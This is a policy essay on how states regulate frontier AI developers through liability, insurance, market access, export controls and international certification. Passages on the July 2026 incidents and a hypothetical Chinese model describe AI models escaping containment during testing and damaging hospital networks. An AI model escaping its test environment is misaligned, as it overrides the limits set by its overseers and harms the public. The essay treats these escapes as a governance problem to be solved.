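| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $52.5 million |
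| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200.5 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society. But a developer that could lose all its assets would choose the basic ones, and a developer that could lose only $500 million to F would choose none.

Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under this rule, the developer would adopt the advanced measures if courts accepted them as reasonable, because spending $50 million and owing no damages is better than an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts insisted on the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to take the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. A host or home state could refuse to let training start without the comprehensive measures, and the developer would adopt them as long as it expected to earn more than $200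 million from the model.

Liability can even make a developer less careful. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing a ruinous judgment might rush out another risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating what their models might do, even though they know more about those risks than anyone else. In 2024 he argued that tort law, which compensates people for injuries, was the best way to regulate AI and that direct regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought dangerous capabilities were emerging and governments urgently needed rules that apply before harm occurs.

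### Bringing the penalty forward

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for putting liability first because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so he proposes punitive damages in cases about smaller accidents that arise from the same risk.

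Suppose that carelessly releasing a model has a 10% chance of closing a hospital and a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $200 million. If a court adds $2 billion to the damages whenever a hospital closes, the developer's expected extra payment is also $200 million (10% of $2 billion). The developer would owe this money after a hospital closes, while it can still pay, rather than only after a catastrophe.

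Weil concedes that this deters only disasters that tend to follow smaller, more likely incidents. A model that behaved well until it caused a catastrophe would give courts nothing to punish beforehand. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such damages would be unprecedented, might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process and would send developers a noisy signal. After the escapes of July 2026, for example, a court would have had to guess how much worse they could have been and how likely that was. F might also struggle to collect these damages abroad. Britain refuses to enforce foreign awards of multiple damages, and courts elsewhere could likewise refuse to enforce punitive ones.

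Insurance could make developers more careful in advance, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect them first. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But commercial insurance seems to reach its limit at about $20 billion, as Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. That is a tenth of the harm in Ramakrishnan's example. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so they might not cover an attack on a hospital network.

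Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants governments to make developers buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill would plausibly bankrupt the smaller developers and might bankrupt OpenAI. The leading developers can probably bear more now. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. Investors have been willing to finance spending on this scale, though Anthropic may not have $20 billion to spare.

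*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, without proof of fault, up to a fixed cap. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but the developer has no financial reason to prevent losses above it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that governments insure those losses and charge riskier developers more. A government could use the premiums as a kind of tax on risk, even for disasters too large for it to pay the claims.

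F could also require approval before a developer releases a model, based on the model's predicted effects, which would avoid the problem of losses nobody can pay for. But the similar rule for mergers, which requires companies to notify regulators, works because the companies have sales to lose. A developer with no business in F could ignore the approval rule. Compulsory insurance has the same weakness, because it requires someone who can stop an uninsured developer from training or selling its model, usually the host state, the home state or a large market. Both proposals therefore need another way to enforce an effects rule against the developer before the harm occurs.

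### Trained once, used everywhere

A large market's rules might shape a model that people use everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two ways it can happen. Companies may sell their EU-compliant product elsewhere because one version is cheaper than two, or other governments may copy the law. The paper predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in both ways, and that companies would be most likely to keep one version if making two meant splitting the product early in development.

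A frontier model is a weaker candidate than the cost of training it twice suggests, because the developer can train one model and add a filter for European users, or block them altogether. At the earlier estimate of $20 million a day for Colossus 2, repeating the four-day run for a European version would use $80 million of cluster time.

The argument works best for duties that a company can't confine to one region. Protecting only the European copy of a model's weights would be pointless, because a thief could take any other copy. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, it knows the results wherever it operates. But a company can still limit refusals to one region, so its model might refuse a risky request in Paris and answer the same request in Toronto.

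Most evidence since 2025 is about documents. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face and found just over 1,500, about 0.03%, that explicitly mentioned the EU AI Act. The mentions were mainly claims of compliance or statements assigning responsibility to users, and some were statements that the Act didn't apply. This is weak evidence about frontier developers, because most models on the platform are much smaller than theirs.

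According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), developers' privacy policies still use terminology from the GDPR, the EU's older data law, but only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. However, a company could improve its defences against biological misuse without changing its privacy policy.

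The product changes that companies have publicly linked to European rules applied only in Europe. For example, Meta and Apple delayed launches there, and Meta excluded Europeans from a Llama licence. There is little public evidence that any developer has changed a model's training or worldwide safeguards because of the AI Act. This could change, since the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

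The United States provides the clearest case of a state changing a model's safeguards for users worldwide. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic added a filter to Fable before restoring the model around the world. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they expected American legislation to be no stricter than Europe's. They may have been right about legislation, but the US government used export controls on a company it could order directly.

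Other governments have been slow to copy the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds similar frameworks only in Peru, which has two laws, and in Canada and Brazil, which are still preparing theirs. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the hope of a single global standard with an alternative in which the EU's approach is one of several and governments learn from each other.

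### Before, during and after the harm

The hooks differ most in what they let a state do before the harm and while it is happening.

| Hook | Before the harm | During the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-location | require tests and security; stop a training run | cut off copies running in the territory | seize equipment, erase local copies, fine the operator |
| Effects | threaten penalties | little, unless the attack passes through local networks | prosecute, fine and award damages, as far as the state can reach |
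| Market-placement | keep the model out until it meets conditions | suspend sales and access | fine the seller, ban the product |
| Person-based | order the state's own company to test or wait | order it to shut down every copy it controls | punish the company and its managers |

A person-based order can work across borders and faster than any of the others. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide on the evening it received the American directive. A host state can act without the company's cooperation, but only against the computers in its territory.

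A state that regulates AI by where its effects are felt can do the least while an attack is under way. Its threat of penalties can still help deter ordinary harms that a developer can afford to pay for but would rather avoid, such as a data breach that costs $30 million. Rules that apply in advance are clearly better for harms too large for any developer to pay for, and the states where the computers or the company are located are best able to enforce them.

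### Five cases

The next table applies each hook to five ways a frontier model could cause harm. A is the developer's home state, B hosts the training, D hosts the inference, and F suffers the harm. The developer may or may not sell in F.

| Case | Compute-location | Effects | Market-placement | Person-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses a hosted model | D can require checks on users and cut off access | F can prosecute the attacker and perhaps fine the developer | states where the model is on sale can require safeguards | A can require safeguards for all customers |
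| The developer publishes the weights | B can require tests before the weights leave; little afterwards | F can sue, but the causal link is weak | F can forbid the release there, but people can still get copies | A can forbid publication |
| A thief takes the weights | B and D can set security standards for their data centres | F can pursue the thief, and the developer if it was careless | can require security for models on sale | A can require security wherever the developer keeps the weights |
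| A model causes harm during testing | B can require isolated test systems and disconnect them | F can act even though the model was never for sale | doubtful if the model is unreleased | A can require containment and incident reports |
| The developer uses a model internally to build the next one | B can inspect and limit the work | nothing until harm occurs | disputed | A can require disclosure, tests or a delay |

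The two approaches differ least on misuse by a customer, because the developer still controls the model and can improve its safeguards. D has less power than it appears to have in the table, since the developer can serve the same customer from another country. The state where the customer lives can arrest them, which may deter misuse more than fining a distant developer.

There is no good option left after a model's weights are openly released. Before release, A can forbid it, while B has to attach conditions to the training run and hope that the developer keeps them after moving the weights. A ban is hard to justify if the model seems safe in the developer's tests, but someone may find a dangerous use a year later. F would probably predict the harm no better than A, and would have less power to prevent it.

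Territorial rules make the most obvious sense against theft, because guards, access controls and network monitoring are all in the data centre. But a developer may keep weights in several countries, and a thief needs only the least secure copy. An order from A to its own company would cover every copy. Once the weights have been stolen and moved, the state that now hosts them may be sheltering the thief or may have carried out the theft itself. F's claim against the developer then depends on showing that better security would have stopped the theft, which is difficult if a capable foreign intelligence service was responsible.

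Regulating by effects has its clearest advantage when a model escapes during testing. A market rule may not cover the model, as the dispute over the July 2026 incidents showed, but F can act because its hospital was damaged. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability also misses escapes from internal deployments, whereas ordinary negligence law covers them. F would still act only after the harm. B could have required the developer to test the model on a network with no route to the internet, and A could have required this at every site, though it would make some tests less realistic.

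Disagreement is sharpest over internal use. Suppose the developer sets ten thousand copies of its unreleased model to work on its successor. No customer has bought anything and nobody outside has been harmed, so the effects hook gives F no reason to act unless F regulates on the basis of predicted effects. But a dangerous capability may first appear at this stage, and by the time the successor is on sale, the developer may already be using it to build another.

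B can at least see that the cluster is busy, but it could still miss what matters, because ten thousand agents running small experiments don't look like one large training run, and each experiment could fall below a compute threshold. B would have to count all of a developer's work in its territory and ask what it was for. A can ask the developer the same question about its work in every country, and California already requires the largest developers' safety plans to cover internal use. But a plan only describes what the developer intends to do. To check whether the developer follows it, A would need inspectors inside the company, and it would need B's consent to inspect the computers there.

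## Which approach better survives conflict with other states

A rule that makes developers careful does little good if another government can get it dropped. A rule survives conflict if it passes three tests:

1. Other states accept the claim as lawful, even if they dislike the rule.
2. The regulating state can enforce it without their help.
3. Retaliation doesn't make the state withdraw it.

A rule's legal strength doesn't always match how well it holds up in a conflict between states. The Dutch order to Nexperia had a very strong legal basis, but it didn't withstand China's retaliation. European governments rejected American sanctions on Iran as unlawful, but most large European companies obeyed them.

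| Test | Compute-location | Effects | Market-placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do other states accept the claim? | almost always | mostly for cartels and hacking, much less for the duties of AI developers | usually, though they may call the rule discriminatory |
| Can the state enforce it alone? | yes, against computers on its soil | only against what the company has there | yes, while the company wants the market |
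| Does it withstand retaliation? | if the host doesn't depend on the other state for chips or trade | if many states share the rule | if the market is large and its exporters can bear the cost |

Retaliation depends less on the hook than on what the two states buy from each other.

### Territorial rules have foreign effects

Other states can accept that B may inspect a building in B without sharing its views on AI safety. But regulating computers at home can still cause conflict, because halting a training run in B costs money elsewhere. By the earlier estimate, leaving a cluster as expensive as Colossus 2 idle for 60 days wastes about $1.2 billion, and the loss would fall on the developer in A and the cloud company from C. If D switched off its inference servers, customers in E could lose their service the same day.

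These losses don't make the orders unlawful, though B may have to pay for them if it has an investment treaty with A or C. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany ordered its nuclear plants to close early. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, had stakes in some of them and took Germany to arbitration. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion to end the arbitration and related lawsuits. The dispute was about compensation, since Germany clearly had the power to close reactors on its own soil. Germany could afford to pay, but the prospect of a similar claim might deter a small host state from issuing such orders at all.

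The events of June 2026 show how other states react when a government cuts off a service their people use. The American order applied to users by nationality, but for people in Europe the result was the same as if Washington had ordered the servers shut down. The order was enforceable. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic obeyed within hours.

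On 14 June the European Commission warned that the US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A spokesperson called the episode another example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty (APA, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The French presidential candidate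 Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

In these statements, the allies complained about discrimination and dependence. None of them denied that the United States could give orders to an American company, and none threatened retaliation. Washington lifted the controls after 18 days, but Anthropic had made concessions and a customer had sued, so it's hard to know whether the allies' protests influenced that decision.

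The allies may respond more slowly, by finding substitutes. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, though many must have begun before the order. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, and remembers Europeans beginning to look for local data centres and providers. He thinks the Anthropic order likewise "brands allies as adversaries".

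Substitutes for the most advanced models will be hard to build. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026 and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that the short-term harm to Europe is limited, because other models could do most of the same work, and that the allies have some leverage in the longer run, since the supply chain for AI chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A state can probably cut off foreign users once without serious consequences for itself, but doing so repeatedly gives them a reason to depend on it less. Washington has already intervened again. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and got approval for a broad launch in July.

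### A host that needs somebody else's chips

The Gulf states have land, energy and money for large data centres, but they need American chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, about five times the power draw of Colossus 2. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres and the agreement included guarantees against diverting the technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

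The arrangement has caused much less friction than the 1982 pipeline dispute, probably because the Gulf states agreed to the conditions before the chips arrived.

Their consent solves the acceptance problem for the United States, but it weakens the host's own rules. Suppose the Emirates ordered an American developer to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi. The order would be lawful and local officials could cut the power, but Washington could then hold back the next shipment of chips. A host in this position can enforce its AI law against foreign developers only as far as its supplier tolerates.

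### Brussels and Washington

The EU's digital rules are the best test of market placement, because the United States has been attacking them for two years. The main targets are the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on platforms.

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations hurt American technology companies. That December the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate from entering the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". The law professor David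 Kaye rejects that accusation as untrue in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026). The Commission said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if it had to defend its regulatory autonomy.

The dispute grew on 21 July 2026, when 25 members of Congress asked Trump to open trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, a 1974 law that lets the president put tariffs on countries that treat American trade unfairly. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026). In October the administration repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA (POLITICO, quoted in Penfrat, 2026). In November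 the American trade representative announced Section 301 findings against 14 economies, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

The US government has mostly complained that the EU singles out American companies, and much less that the EU has no right to regulate what they sell in Europe. American courts offer the companies little help. In *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gmeiner (2026) considers what happens if an American developer applies the EU's AI rules to all its users, including rules that would raise free speech problems if Congress passed them. Users would have no constitutional claim, because the US Constitution protects speech from the government and no American official has forced the company to do anything. Gmeiner expects the pressure to move to Congress, though so far most of it has come from the White House.

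The EU has kept enforcing its rules. It fined Google after more than a year of American threats, and the Commission has since turned to OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act. But resistance could become expensive. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff would raise more than €5 billion a year, roughly six times the Google fine. American importers would pay part of it, but much of the rest would fall on steelmakers and other exporters with no stake in the dispute, who would press Brussels to settle. The EU also delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in 2026, but European companies had asked for the delay too, so it isn't clear how much the threats contributed.

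Countries with smaller markets are less able to resist pressure from other states. Canada planned to start collecting a digital services tax from large technology companies on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. About three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States. If state F in the running example depends on A to a similar degree, it should expect A to respond the same way to a safety rule that seriously slowed A's developers.

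### When effects rules stop causing quarrels

An effects rule can fail even if no other state retaliates. Britain's Online Safety Act covers some foreign websites that pose a material risk of significant harm to people in Britain, even if the sites don't target British users. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, but that relies on territorial power over the providers.

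Effects rules against cartels once caused just as much trouble but now rarely do, mainly because other states came to ban the same conduct and claim the same reach. A government that prosecutes foreign cartels itself can hardly object when another does. Britain, which passed the 1980 Act to resist American antitrust suits, made price-fixing a crime in 2002, and well over a hundred jurisdictions now have competition laws.

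A shared rule also helps with enforcement, because states normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to let the United States extradite Ian Norris, a British executive, for price-fixing, because it had not been a crime in Britain when he allegedly did it. He went to America two years later on charges of obstructing justice. In 2014 Germany extradited Romano Pisciotti, an Italian, to face American charges of rigging bids for marine hoses, which was also a crime in Germany.

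Even in antitrust, where conflict over effects rules has eased, governments still object when private plaintiffs seek triple damages over foreign sales. Effects rules also still cause conflict when a government backs the cartel, as in the uranium and vitamin C cases.

States already widely agree that attacks like the one on the hospital in F should be crimes. About 80 have joined the Budapest Convention of 2001, which requires them to outlaw hacking. If E has joined, F has a fair chance of getting the attacker prosecuted or extradited. But states don't agree on what a developer must do to prevent misuse.

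*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in "nearly everything else". Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself and set a numerical threshold. Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls between the two. Home governments also see developers, like the uranium producers, as national assets.

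The United States and China are the states whose agreement would matter most. According to Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks.

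None of this determines what a developer must do or which state may punish it. The incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese model escaped and damaged a hospital in Ohio, the Chinese and US governments could use the channel to exchange facts before either announced penalties.

### How regulators have shared cases

States with overlapping claims have mostly managed them by agreeing on who acts first and who shares evidence, usually without trying to settle who has jurisdiction.

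Under a 1991 agreement, the American antitrust authorities and the European Commission tell each other about cases that may affect the other's important interests, and take those interests into account. Either side can also ask the other to act against conduct on the other's territory, which lawyers call positive comity. Under a second agreement, from 1998, the side asking for help will normally suspend its own case if the conduct takes place mainly in the other's territory and is aimed mainly at that territory, provided the other side deals with the conduct properly. The 1998 agreement doesn't cover mergers.

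In 1997 the US Justice Department asked the Commission to investigate claims that European airlines were disadvantaging Sabre, an American booking system, in favour of Amadeus, which they partly owned. Air France agreed to treat Sabre fairly in 2000. Formal requests like this have been very rare, though officials talk to each other constantly. Neither agreement obliges either side to drop a case, and the Commission still blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001. The authorities normally can't exchange a company's confidential information without its consent. An AI agreement with that limit would leave F without the information it would most want, the developer's test results.

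Securities regulators went further in sharing evidence. In 2002 their international organisation, IOSCO, adopted a memorandum under which members obtain bank records, trading records and witness statements for each other. A regulator can join only if it shows that its own law lets it do this. About 130 have signed, and requests rose from 56 in 2003 to more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. A similar memorandum for AI could let F's regulator ask D's regulator for the logs of the conversation in which the user in E obtained the malicious code.

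The memorandum isn't legally binding, and a regulator may refuse a request that conflicts with its national interest. That exception matters more for AI than for share trading, because model weights and security tests are much closer to state secrets than brokerage records are. China's regulator signed in 2007, but for years American inspectors couldn't examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York, because China treated the audit papers as sensitive. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that would eventually have barred those companies from American markets. Requests for cooperation had failed to secure access, but under this threat China agreed in August 2022 to inspections in Hong Kong, and that December the American audit regulator reported full access.

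**Substituted compliance** goes further, because one state lets companies follow another's rules instead of its own. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and the EU both wrote rules for banks that trade swaps. In December 2013 the American derivatives regulator accepted a number of rules in the EU, Japan and four other jurisdictions as comparable to its own, so a German bank dealing with Americans could satisfy both sides by following those European rules. California's SB 53 includes a small version of this for AI, under which state officials may let developers report safety incidents under a federal standard instead.

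A state can defer to another state's supervision of frontier developers only if the other state has binding rules worth accepting. The deferring state can also withhold recognition to press for concessions on other matters. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse because it wanted progress in unrelated talks. Courts can also overturn these arrangements, as the EU's Court of Justice has done with two agreements on data transfers to the United States.

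### Certifying states

The most developed proposal to apply such devices to AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would create an International AI Organization to certify states, leaving national regulators to license and inspect companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. Participating states agree on minimum standards for developers, data centres and regulators.
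2. The organisation checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified states refuse AI products whose supply chains include an uncertified state.
4. They can also stop exporting AI chips and models to uncertified states.

Aviation works much the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could no longer add flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same international standards.

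The proposal should be fairly easy for states to accept, since each controls only its own imports and exports. To strengthen enforcement, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each state hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this condition a state that didn't want to punish would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

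Trager and colleagues admit that the stricter version could unravel if a key state left, which is a serious weakness because so much of the world's AI compute is in the United States. When the FAA downgrades a country's safety rating, American travellers can fly with other countries' airlines, but if the United States failed certification, the other members would have to do without most of the world's frontier models. Tracing supply chains would also be difficult, because a car part designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car part. And since national regulators would carry out inspections, partly to protect companies' secrets, other members would have to trust US regulators' inspections of American developers.

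Under Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, an international agency would monitor national rules, and only states that passed could import advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But China makes some of its own chips and smuggles others in. Belfield says the case for the proposal would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or developers could spread training over many sites, and both are happening.

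*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours certifying AI systems through networks of accreditation bodies that already recognise each other's certificates for other products. This would need less diplomacy, but a certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model will misbehave after release. A company that pays for its own certificate also has some choice over who issues it.

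### Joining host duties to market access

A combined design would give each state a job it can do on its own territory. It would keep the certificate that B could issue after testing a model and that D could require before hosting it, and E and F would also admit only certified models to their markets. If A protests, B can answer that it regulates a building in B, and F can answer that it regulates sales in F, so neither has to claim authority over what the developer does in A.

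The combination also makes leaving B less attractive. Suppose B's tests would idle the cluster for 60 days and cost the developer $1.2 billion, and the developer could avoid them by training in an uncertified state. If only F required a certificate, and the developer earned $500 million a year there, it would do better to leave B and give up that revenue. If five such markets required one, leaving would cost $2.5 billion a year. The audit dispute with China suggests that companies and governments respond to this kind of pressure, at least when it comes from a market as large as New York.

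A developer that uses its model only internally still doesn't need a certificate, and people in F can still download uncertified weights. An effects rule could cover some of the harm from both, and F could defend the rule abroad more easily if it applied it only to breaches of standards the group had already agreed on. A state outside the group could also complain that the certificates are trade discrimination, as Washington does about the DMA.

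The hardest problem is the United States, which hosts the most AI computing, is home to most leading developers and is the state most willing to retaliate with tariffs. If it joined, the group would cover most of the world's frontier training. Without it, the group could keep the same rules, but would have to either admit uncertified American models or ban them and justify the ban to its own hospitals and companies.
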